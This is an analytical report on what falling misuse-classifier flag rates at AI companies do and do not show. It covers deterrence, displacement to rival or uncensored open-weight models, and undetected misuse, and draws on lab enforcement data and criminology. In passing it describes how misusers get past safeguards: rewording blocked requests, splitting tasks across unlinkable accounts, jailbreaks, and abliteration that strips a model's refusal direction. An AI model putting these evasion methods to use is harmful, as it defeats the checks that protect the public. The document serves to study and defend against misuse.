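# Why classifier flags fall: deterred, displaced and undetected misuse of AI systems

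## What a flag rate counts and why it can fall

Companies that sell access to large language models forbid certain uses, such as help with biological weapons, malware or fraud. They receive far more requests than their staff could read, so they screen them with classifiers, which are models that score a request, a response or a whole conversation for signs of prohibited use. A classifier flags any item whose score passes a threshold the company has set for blocking or review. The flag rate is the fraction of items screened in a given period that are flagged.

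A flag rate can fall because misuse has fallen, but it can also fall while misuse continues. People whose requests used to trigger the classifier may have switched to a rival service or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. They may also still be misusing the same service through new accounts, by working in small steps that each look harmless, or by wording requests in ways the classifier doesn't flag.

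### From a request to a ban

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic has deployed to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a very small classifier called a linear probe computes a running score from the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model has to produce anyway. The probe averages its score over recent text so that one odd word does not trigger the second stage. If the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange (the request and the answer so far) to a larger classifier, itself a language model trained for the job. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the larger classifier's by 0.45, and uses the sum to decide whether to refuse the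 request.

Over a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. These rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a flag rate means little unless we know which stage it describes. Here, "flag" always refers to the final decision.

The response to a flag varies. When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system passes the request to a less capable model, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes increasingly strict responses for businesses that build on its models. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks. A business whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning by email, and if such requests continue past a set time, usually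 seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. If the business has given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can block a single user instead.

Bans affect the flag rate because a banned account sends no more requests and so adds no more flags, whether the person behind it has given up or opened another account.

A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent users. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues generally set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they used to represent ordinary conversation. A flag rate therefore depends partly on the threshold the developer chose.

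### The accounting formula

Two properties of a classifier link the misuse on a service to the flags that the developer counts. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Write N for the number of requests in a period, π for the share of them that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then:

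flags = N[πr + (1 − π)f]

The classifier flags a fraction r of the Nπ harmful requests and wrongly flags a fraction f of the N(1 − π) harmless ones. Dividing the total number of flagged requests by N gives the flag rate.

The developer knows N and the number of flags. By having people review the flagged items, it can also split the total into true flags, Nπr, and false flags, N(1 − π)f. But this gives only the product of π and r, not their separate values. True flags halve if either harmful requests or recall halves, and the developer can't tell which happened from the flagged items alone. It needs a separate estimate of recall, for instance from an audit of traffic that the classifier let pass.

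Because harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate f has to be very low for the flag count to mostly reflect misuse. Suppose a service receives ten million requests, 2,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 0.8, so it flags 1,600 harmful requests and misses 400. If f is 0.001, the classifier also raises about 10,000 false flags, and halving the misuse would reduce total flags by only about 7%. If f is 0.0001, it raises about 1,000 false flags, for a total of about 2,600 flags and a flag rate of 0.026%. The discussion below starts from this second case.

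### One fall in flags, three worlds

Some months later, the classifier raises only 1,800 flags on another ten million requests. This drop could have happened in at least three ways.

In world A the safeguard has deterred the missing misuse, so people who would otherwise have attempted it now don't attempt it anywhere. In world B the safeguard has displaced it to another model, service or method. In world C it is undetected. All the misusers are still there, but they have adapted, meaning that they have changed their behaviour in response to the safeguard to lower their chance of being flagged, and recall has halved.

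| | Before | A: deterred | B: displaced | C: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests on the service | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests moved elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| True flags | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| False flags (about) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags (about) | 2,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Harmful requests missed on the service | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |

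In each world, the developer's chart shows the same drop of about 31%, and a reviewer who checked every flag would find 800 genuine cases among 1,800. But the number of harmful requests that go undetected halves in worlds A and B and triples in world C.

World B looks as good as world A from inside the service. But if the other service screens nothing, misusers in world B get answers to 1,200 harmful requests, 200 from this service and 1,000 from the other, which is the same total as in world C. The harm may still differ, because it depends on uplift, the harm that an actor can do with a given model beyond what the alternatives would allow, and a weaker model elsewhere may offer less of it.

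The worlds are pure cases, and a real service will usually see a mixture. For example, harmful requests might have fallen to 1,600 while recall fell to 0.5, which again makes 800 true flags. That count is compatible with any number of harmful requests from 800 upwards. If recall had fallen to 0.1, there would be 8,000 harmful requests, and misuse would have quadrupled while flags fell. Only an argument that recall has stayed roughly the same can rule that out.

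A service also can't always tell from its request log whether people have split a harmful task among several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) that the log can be identical whether or not separate users pool the answers they receive.

### Innocent causes to rule out first

The flag rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to misusers. The developer may have raised the threshold, which lowers both false positives and recall. It may have retrained the classifier. If retraining cuts f by 85% in the example and changes nothing else, false flags drop from 1,000 to 150 and total flags from 2,600 to 1,750, a slightly bigger fall than in any of the three worlds. Or harmless traffic may have grown. Ten million more harmless requests add about 1,000 false flags, raising the total to 3,600 but lowering the flag rate from 0.026%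 to 0.018%, the same rate as in worlds A, B and C. A dated record of thresholds and classifier versions would show the developer's own changes, and reporting counts beside rates would show growth in traffic. Reviewing the flags also helps distinguish retraining from the three worlds, since about 91% of flags would be genuine after the retraining, against 44% in those worlds.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* warned customers that benign technical work would sometimes set off the checks. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, adding more detail on benign uses, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company also says it verified that the new classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use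 research requests, but that statement doesn't include a recall figure, and a small loss of recall could easily go unnoticed in a change this large. Fable 5's biology flags would have dropped sharply that month, and it would be a mistake to attribute any of that drop to a change in misusers' behavior.

A change of rules can also lower the flag rate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's own account, *Made with Fable 5.1*, attributes part of this drop to wider permissions, since customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Requests that were off limits in August were allowed in September. Such a change alters what π refers to in the formula, so flag rates from before and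 after it don't measure the same thing.

Growth in harmless traffic can also change f, which depends on who the harmless users are. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. With the same classifier and threshold, it wrongly flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, which is written to be hard for experts. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A service's flag rate will therefore probably fall if it signs up a thousand accountants and rise if it signs up a thousand chemists, even if misuse stays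 the same.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a fair amount about enforcement. The longest series here is Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts, which comes from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
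| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this does not show that misuse rose. The two earlier editions attribute bans to violations of the Usage Policy, the list of forbidden uses. The two later ones add breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. The count therefore treats a ban for seeking malware the same as a ban for signing up from an unsupported country to get help with homework. The series also omits the total number of accounts, so readers cannot tell what share was banned.

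Appeals give limited evidence of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals (3%) in the second half of 2025, and about 42,000 on 398,000 (11%) in the first half of 2026. The company may have banned accounts more broadly, including more innocent users, or it may have granted appeals more readily. These figures cover only people who appealed, so the false positive rate of the bans remains unknown.

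Anthropic's child-safety numbers come closer to a count of flags because the latest edition sorts them by method of detection. Of 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to detect new ones. It is still hard to infer a trend, because the previous edition's total of 5,005 was for "pieces of content", and one report may not equal one piece.

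The companies publish cases as well as totals. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists reports on enforcement actions and threat intelligence among the company's public documents. Anthropic's collection of cases is the most systematic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk and found that the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are moving to more dangerous work. As further evidence, they report that requests for help with finding accounts inside a compromised network became more common, while requests connected with phishing became less common.

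That may well be true, but the study included only accounts that Anthropic had caught, and the analysts then picked those for which they had enough detail. If detection of high-risk users improved during the year, their share of the caught accounts would rise even if the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The study is good evidence about what some misusers do, but it cannot show how many there are, and its claim that their number is growing needs evidence other than these 832 accounts.

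Published flag rates are scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues report the clearest one, 0.05%, which covers one model, one family of weapons-related risks and one month, December 2025. The figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without its decisions reaching users, so misusers could not react to blocks from the new system. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes another Anthropic figure, a forecast at launch that a Fable 5 safeguard against the development of competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That safeguard concerns commercial rivals more than dangerous misuse.

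The 0.05% also shows that people read flag rates differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all production queries that the system refused. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the same number as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The two descriptions agree only if practically every flag is false. That may be nearly true on a service where almost nobody asks about nerve agents, but in the running example the flag rate is 2.6 times the false positive rate. An engineer who wants fewer annoyed customers treats a lower flag rate as a success by definition, and Cunningham and colleagues mark lower as better in their comparison of systems. Used this way, the flag rate doesn't measure whether misuse went up or down.

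Their comparison gives another reason not to treat flags as a measure of misuse, because flags fell while the classifier, as far as hired testers could establish, improved. Their version of the older system refused 0.073% of production queries, and the new system refused 0.050%. Between the two systems, the rate at which the testers found serious ways around the safeguard fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts.

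Recall would distinguish world C from world A, but the available recall figures come from tests. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation, and that OpenAI acknowledged that the test left out users who reword a blocked request and try again. This figure measures performance on prompts that the testers had collected. Real misusers choose their own prompts and can change them at any time, but the score won't reflect those changes until someone runs a new test.

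None of these publications gives an outsider enough data to carry out the analysis in the three-world example. The analysis requires, for each period and each kind of misuse, the number of requests screened, the number of flags, the threshold and classifier version in use, the share of flags that reviewers upheld, and an estimate of recall on live traffic. The ban series includes none of these, and the 0.05% figure is a rate for a single month. A developer could hold most of this data internally, and would need it before citing a falling flag rate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Even the full list would not distinguish world A from world B, because the thousand requests that moved away in world B appear only in someone else's log, or perhaps in no log if they went to a downloaded model.

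## Misusers who leave for open-weight models and rival services

Blocked requests may disappear or move elsewhere, depending mostly on the misuser's other options. Someone who keeps getting refusals can try to get around them, switch to another model, do the work without a model, or give up.

### The choice a blocked misuser faces

A simple way to compare these options is to give each one a payoff:

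payoff = V − C − pL

V is what the option's help is worth to the misuser, allowing for requests the model refuses. C is the money, skill and time the option takes. The last term is the expected loss from detection, where p is the chance that someone detects the misuse and L is what the misuser would then lose, which could range from an account to their freedom. Dropping the project has a payoff of zero.

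A misuser's choice depends on S, the payoff of staying on the service, and E, the payoff of the best option elsewhere. "Elsewhere" includes rival services, downloaded models and older methods that use no AI, such as ready-made hacking scripts. A misuser stays if S is positive and at least as large as E, moves if E is positive and larger than S, and gives up if neither is positive.

A safeguard lowers S because refusals reduce V, time spent rewording requests raises C, and monitoring raises p, but it does not change E. The table shows three invented misusers. Their payoffs are in dollars, and for simplicity they face no risk of detection elsewhere.

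| | Staying, before the safeguard | Staying, after it | Going elsewhere | Choice after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who wants malware | 100 − 20 − 5 = 75 | 30 − 40 − 50 = −60 | 60 − 90 − 0 = −30 | Gives up |
| Gang that writes scam messages | 1,000 − 50 − 50 = 900 | 600 − 200 − 300 = 100 | 800 − 150 − 0 = 650 | Moves |
| Skilled network intruder | 5,000 − 200 − 100 = 4,700 | 4,000 − 500 − 500 = 3,000 | 2,000 − 300 − 0 = 1,700 | Stays |

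All three use the service before the safeguard is added. Afterwards the gang and the novice leave, but the safeguard has deterred only the novice. The gang has moved elsewhere, because E is positive for the gang and negative for the novice, and the developer can't control whether E is positive. If the developer tightened the classifier until the intruder's payoff from staying fell below 1,700, she would move too, but no amount of tightening would make her give up.

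Deterrence can also wear off without a change at the service. Suppose a website starts selling access to an uncensored chatbot, which cuts the novice's cost of going elsewhere from 90 to 20. E rises from −30 to 40, and he resumes the project. His flags stopped months ago, so the flag rate doesn't change.

The benefit of pushing a misuser out depends on how much worse the alternative is. The gang loses a fifth of the value of the model's help by moving, from 1,000 to 800. The intruder would lose three-fifths. If value to the misuser is a fair guide to harm, driving out the intruder would be well worth doing, even though she would carry on with a weaker model, but driving out the gang achieves rather little.

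The example also suggests that the misusers who remain are more serious on average. The other two leave, but the intruder stays because the service is worth so much to her. This may have added to the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found among the accounts Anthropic banned, though this is a guess.

### What the alternatives offer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Moonshot released the weights four days after the assessment was published. An intruder who switched to Kimi K3 would therefore lose a good deal of capability, but the model's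 guardrails would do little to stop them.

For much everyday misuse, a gap like this hardly matters. In the scams covered by OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple work such as translation. In its cyber cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. The attackers mostly gained speed and more fluent phishing emails. A much weaker model can translate a scam message, so these groups could probably have switched to one and lost little. The cases date from 2025, though, and newer models may help attackers more.

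The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and will not run on a home computer, so a misuser has to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Smaller models run on ordinary machines, but Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that the offline models circulating on cybercrime forums are generally far less useful than mainstream services. They are also slower, need substantial hardware and never improve.

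A misuser who does not want to set anything up can subscribe to a website that runs a model without refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such site, Muah.AI, has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. For some kinds of misuse, then, going elsewhere costs about as much as an ordinary chatbot subscription.

### How many models come without refusals

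Lin and colleagues set out to count what they call uncensored models, meaning open-weight models that lack working safeguards against harmful requests. Some developers make them by training a model on harmful text, or on ordinary text with every refusal deleted. Another method, abliteration, takes less computation because it needs no training. The developer finds the direction in the model's internal activations that refusals depend on and removes it, which leaves the model unable to refuse. Other developers then merge these models or compress them to fit smaller machines.

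Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, held over 700,000 language models by June 2024, too many to install and question one at a time, so Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to help identify uncensored ones. They first searched the library for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of mainstream models, which gave them 17,104 models to examine and 1,309 associated datasets. They drew a graph that linked each item to the models and datasets used to build it, and labelled some items by hand, including 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models. The network then inferred the remaining labels from each item's description and from the items linked to it in the graph. For example, a model with a vague description is probably uncensored if it was built from an uncensored model and trained on a toxic dataset.

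The network identified 11,598 uncensored models. Its precision and recall were both just under 99% on the models labelled by hand, but those labels came largely from what developers said about their own models, so the researchers also put 55 harmful questions to each of a sample of 84 uncensored and 22 censored models. The uncensored models answered 69% of the time and the censored ones 23%. For questions about malware, the rates were 89% and 30%. The test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, and other language models graded how harmful the reply was. The test is therefore a much better measure of whether a model will answer than of whether the malware would work.

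A 2026 pilot by counter-terrorism specialists had similar results. They put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two downloadable builds whose makers had removed the refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% when requests stated a harmful purpose to 42% when they were presented as research. A blocked misuser may therefore not need an uncensored model, since an ordinary one with a different weakness might comply. The testers asked each question once and never followed up, so a persistent user would presumably get further.

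The download figures in Lin and colleagues' study are less alarming than they look. Uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% of them had more than 10,000. The ten most popular, which include three Mistral models and three from the older GPT-Neo family, account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half of the total. One of the uncensored models, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose base model with no built-in moderation, and people download it for many legitimate projects.

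The researchers also looked for services built on these models. Of 188 web applications listed in AI-tool directories, 52 ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 open-source applications on GitHub and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Some of these offered malicious code or help with hacking, but many offered erotic role-play or unrestricted chat. People who use the role-play and chat services would rarely have set off a classifier for weapons or malware.

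E is therefore probably positive for many misusers, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone left a closed service, because nobody knows what the downloaders used before. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, but open-weight models of every kind were multiplying then, and the rise would probably have happened even if the closed services had relaxed their rules.

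### When one actor uses several models

The best evidence on particular misusers comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding actors who seemed to use several AI models, and gave three examples.

Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, returned to ChatGPT. Its operators used it to write scripts for news-style videos, and sometimes to write prompts for a separate video generator that OpenAI could not identify. They also made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before. They probably didn't just switch to a rival image generator, because VIGINUM, a French government agency, had observed that AI images became much rarer in the operation's output after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. They may have given up on images, or decided that video would bring a bigger audience.

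In the second example, a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug malware, and asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm that they used DeepSeek this way. In the third, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called A2Z in 2024, and the following year Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service that OpenAI linked to the actor behind A2Z.

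None of this shows that a safeguard pushed anyone out. People use several models for ordinary reasons, such as one being good at text and another at video. OpenAI thinks a marketing company probably ran Stop News, and such a company would use several models even if none had ever refused its requests. Using the video generator more may even lead it to request more scripts from ChatGPT.

There is also a selection problem, because OpenAI sees only people who use its service. The people its records show using several models are, almost by definition, people who haven't entirely left, so a misuser who met a refusal and left for good would not appear among them.

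To show displacement, an investigator would need to see a misuser who regularly gets some kind of help from only one service lose that help on a known date, because the service starts refusing it or bans the account. The requests would then stop, and the same person would soon be doing the same work with a different model. It would also help to know that similar misusers whom the safeguard did not affect stayed with the service. If they left too, a cheaper or better rival might have drawn everyone away. Researchers have made such comparisons for crime and online abuse, but OpenAI's cases have no comparison group.

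OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest case. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan's six elements included negative comments, complaints about the cost of living and emails from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now under way. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms from late October, along with memes that did not seem to come from its own models.

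In this case, ChatGPT refused first, and the work then went on without its help in planning. It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user claimed elsewhere that teams in the same province had experimented with running DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing ties those models to the Takaichi plan. The user also claimed that the province had 300 human operators. Since the request to ChatGPT already contained all six elements, a colleague could have finished the plan in an afternoon. Under the definitions used here, that would still count as displaced misuse, because the work moved to another method.

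The case also shows that a misuser can move one task off the service and keep another on it, as this user did by taking the planning elsewhere and returning for the editing. A classifier that judged each request alone might have flagged the planning but not the editing, since polishing a status report is ordinary office work. Flags from the account would then have fallen while the campaign went from a draft to live posts.

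| Case | Did a refusal or ban come first? | What happened next? | Is the replacement known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Yes, in 2024 | Returned to ChatGPT and added AI video | No |
| Phishing accounts | Not as a reason for asking about DeepSeek | Unknown | DeepSeek considered, use unconfirmed |
| A2Z actor | Yes, in 2024 | Linked operation on Anthropic's service | Yes, but earlier use is unknown |
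| Takaichi campaign | Yes, mid-October 2025 | Campaign ran within weeks | No |

The A2Z case is the only one in which the other service is known, but it is unclear when the actor started using it. If the actor already had accounts with both companies before OpenAI's ban, the ban may not have shifted any misuse to the other service.

In two later cases, however, misusers used ChatGPT even though a capable Chinese model would have been much less trouble. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so they had to connect through VPNs, which hide a user's location. ChatGPT also refused some of the first group's requests for insults against a Chinese dissident.

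OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't. The payoff S was evidently larger than E for these people, despite the extra cost and the risk of a ban. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing American English, or perhaps they were used to it. Anyone who assumes that blocked misusers will go straight to open-weight models has to explain why these groups went out of their way to avoid a free alternative with few restrictions.

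### What misusers say among themselves

Company reports cover people the company has caught. Hughes and colleagues, a group centred on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, studied what people involved in cybercrime tell each other, using CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. A statistical model sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

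Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in unrestricted models on these forums but very little use. If safeguards were driving large numbers of criminals to such models, the forums should be full of talk about using them. Sellers advertised "Dark AI" products, supposedly chatbots for crime, the best known being WormGPT. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners were learning from these tools or building working software with them. Many reviewers called the tools useless. People claiming to have developed one of them admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could match it by jailbreaking ChatGPT (wording requests to get past its refusals). Talk of Dark AI has declined since early 2024.

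Lin and colleagues found more than eleven thousand uncensored models but only 32 listings for them on the three forums they checked. The supply is large, but criminal demand for these models appears modest, at least on underground forums.

Forum posts suggest that the mainstream services' safeguards make some difference. Early on, forum members shared jailbreaks that worked. After late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many noted that DeepSeek refused less than American models, and the discussion shifted towards jailbreaks for offline open-weight models, which no company can patch. This is the closest the forum data comes to showing displacement, because people started talking about alternatives after the safeguards tightened. But the researchers did not follow individuals from one model to another, and people who discuss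 a jailbreak for an offline model don't necessarily use it.

Prices are another sign. In 2023 one seller offered to make fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each, or 90 for $75. People pay for such a service only if making the pictures themselves is too much trouble, and Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price over time as a measure of how well guardrails work. This price is part of C in the payoff formula, and a steady fall would mean that going elsewhere was getting easier.

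Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough friction to keep beginners from misusing AI on a large scale. Their findings also allow an explanation that gives guardrails less credit. Beginners who obtained unrestricted chatbots got little use from them, because they could not tell when the code was wrong or how to fix it. For these people V may be low with any current model, whether or not it refuses. Most of them were already using ready-made scripts, which are cheap and come with advice from other forum members. The novice in the example above might do the same, in which case the safeguard has returned him to an older method without deterring his misuse.

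More skilled forum members mostly had no reason to leave, because they used mainstream chatbots for generic programming, which needs no jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026, they found that members had taken up Anthropic's Claude in large numbers since January, mainly for the ordinary coding that an illegal business needs. Members also resell accounts on the main services, so someone who is banned can buy another account instead of switching to an open-weight model.

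The study covers only forums that anyone can join, while professional gangs, state hackers and invitation-only groups talk elsewhere. A person who has found a profitable use for an uncensored model also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would advertise such a success and that members would gain status from showing it off. This is persuasive for small-time criminals but much less so for an intelligence service. Of the 3,203 threads the researchers read closely, a language model had picked 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding, and they warn that this sample would have been misleading without the random threads they read beside it. Cybercrime forums also provide almost no evidence about people who want help with biological weapons, who may have no ready-made script to use.

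The forum data don't show whether unrestricted models disappointed these users because such models are of little help to criminals in general, or because the ones available were weak. WormGPT-style products ran on small, old models, and the offline models that members later shared were well behind the commercial services. If weakness was the problem, a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed would raise E for many people at once, and misusers who had given up or tolerated the safeguards might switch to it. The extended sample ends on 10 July 2026, before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

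## How much crime and abuse moved when it was blocked elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement since the 1970s. They have an advantage over AI companies because police record crime both where someone intervened and where no one did. If a city gates the alleys behind one row of houses, researchers can check whether burglaries rise a few streets away. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for car theft, hijackings, banned online communities and attacks on websites. Their results range from no visible displacement to crime returning to its earlier level within weeks.

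### The ways crime can move

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for American police, lists five kinds of displacement. If gated alleys stop burglars from getting into houses at the back, the burglars might go to a street without gates (place), come when residents leave the gates open (time), break into shops (target), get in at the front (method) or start robbing people in the street (offence). In each case the same offenders carry on. If the police arrest a burglar and somebody else takes over his area, criminologists call that replacement.

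These categories apply fairly well to AI services. A fraudster who switches to a rival chatbot has changed place, and one who rewords a blocked request has changed method. Criminologists would call both displacement, but the reworded request counts here as undetected misuse because the original service still provides the help.

Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. A misuser's move to a much weaker model is probably benign. Moving to a model that is nearly as good and runs on the misuser's own computer could be malign, because nobody else would see requests that might have revealed a serious plot.

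Crime can also fall in places where no new measure was introduced, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. According to Guerette, this happens because offenders may not know how far a measure reaches and so avoid a wider area than they need to, or because they may decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. After an intensive police crackdown on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, for example, disorder also fell in the surrounding areas.

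### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a number that compares what happened next door with what the measure achieved. It needs crime counts from three areas. A is the treated area, B is the area that crime might move to, and C is a control area that the measure could not have affected. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the weighted displacement quotient is:

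WDQ = [(B1/C1) − (B0/C0)] / [(A1/C1) − (A0/C0)]

Suppose burglaries in A fall from 100 to 60, burglaries in B rise from 100 to 110, and burglaries in C stay at 200. The numerator is 110/200 − 100/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. The WDQ is therefore −0.25, which means a quarter of the drop in A's burglaries was displaced, since A had 40 fewer and B had 10 more.

A quotient of zero means no displacement, and one below −1 means that the increase in B was larger than the gain in A. A positive quotient means that B improved too, which is called diffusion of benefits. Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere. If C had risen from 200 to 220 in the example, the WDQ would be zero, because B would have risen by the same proportion as C.

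Guerette gives the counts from a police project to reduce disorder in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. These counts give a WDQ of about 0.26, somewhat lower than the value Guerette reports. If the neighbourhood and the surrounding area had followed the control area's trend, they would have had about 131 more crimes than they did, roughly 104 in the neighbourhood and 27 around it.

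The quotient can mislead if the measure did little or nothing. When A barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and a chance movement in B produces a very large WDQ. If crime in A rose, the signs flip, and an increase in B looks like diffusion. An analyst should therefore check that A improved before reading the quotient. The choice of B also matters, because a hundred displaced burglaries that would be obvious in the next neighbourhood would not be noticeable in the figures for a whole country. Guerette's slides on the subject also list the weighted displacement difference, a related statistic that can be tested for significance.

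To calculate the WDQ, an AI company would need to count harmful requests, including those its classifier misses, as the earlier three-world example shows. Assume the control is steady. In world A, harmful requests on the service fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and none appear elsewhere, so the WDQ is 0. In world B, 1,000 appear elsewhere, so the WDQ is −1. In world C, nobody has stopped or moved, so there is no gain to divide by. But a developer in world C who counted true flags instead of harmful requests would see a fall from 1,600 to 800, find nothing elsewhere and calculate a WDQ of 0, the same as in world A. Police counts are less prone to this error because burglary victims usually report the crime however the burglar got in.

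### What happened after crime-prevention projects

The broadest evidence comes from a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers, which Guerette summarises in his guide. They collected more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and gates that change the setting of a crime rather than the offender's motives. Of these, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion, often for several kinds, which gave 572 separate checks. For each check, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was consistent with either.

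| What might have changed | Checks | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of movement, however small, not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 of the studies had the data to compare how much crime moved to other places with how much was prevented. In those, less crime moved than was prevented on average, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

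Guerette concludes that diffusion is about as likely as displacement, which is true of the total, but the total depends heavily on the checks for place. In the other four rows, displacement was more common than diffusion. Combined, 28% of their checks found displacement and 17% found diffusion. This matters for AI services, where a misuser's easiest response may be to change method, though only 49 of the 572 checks looked at method.

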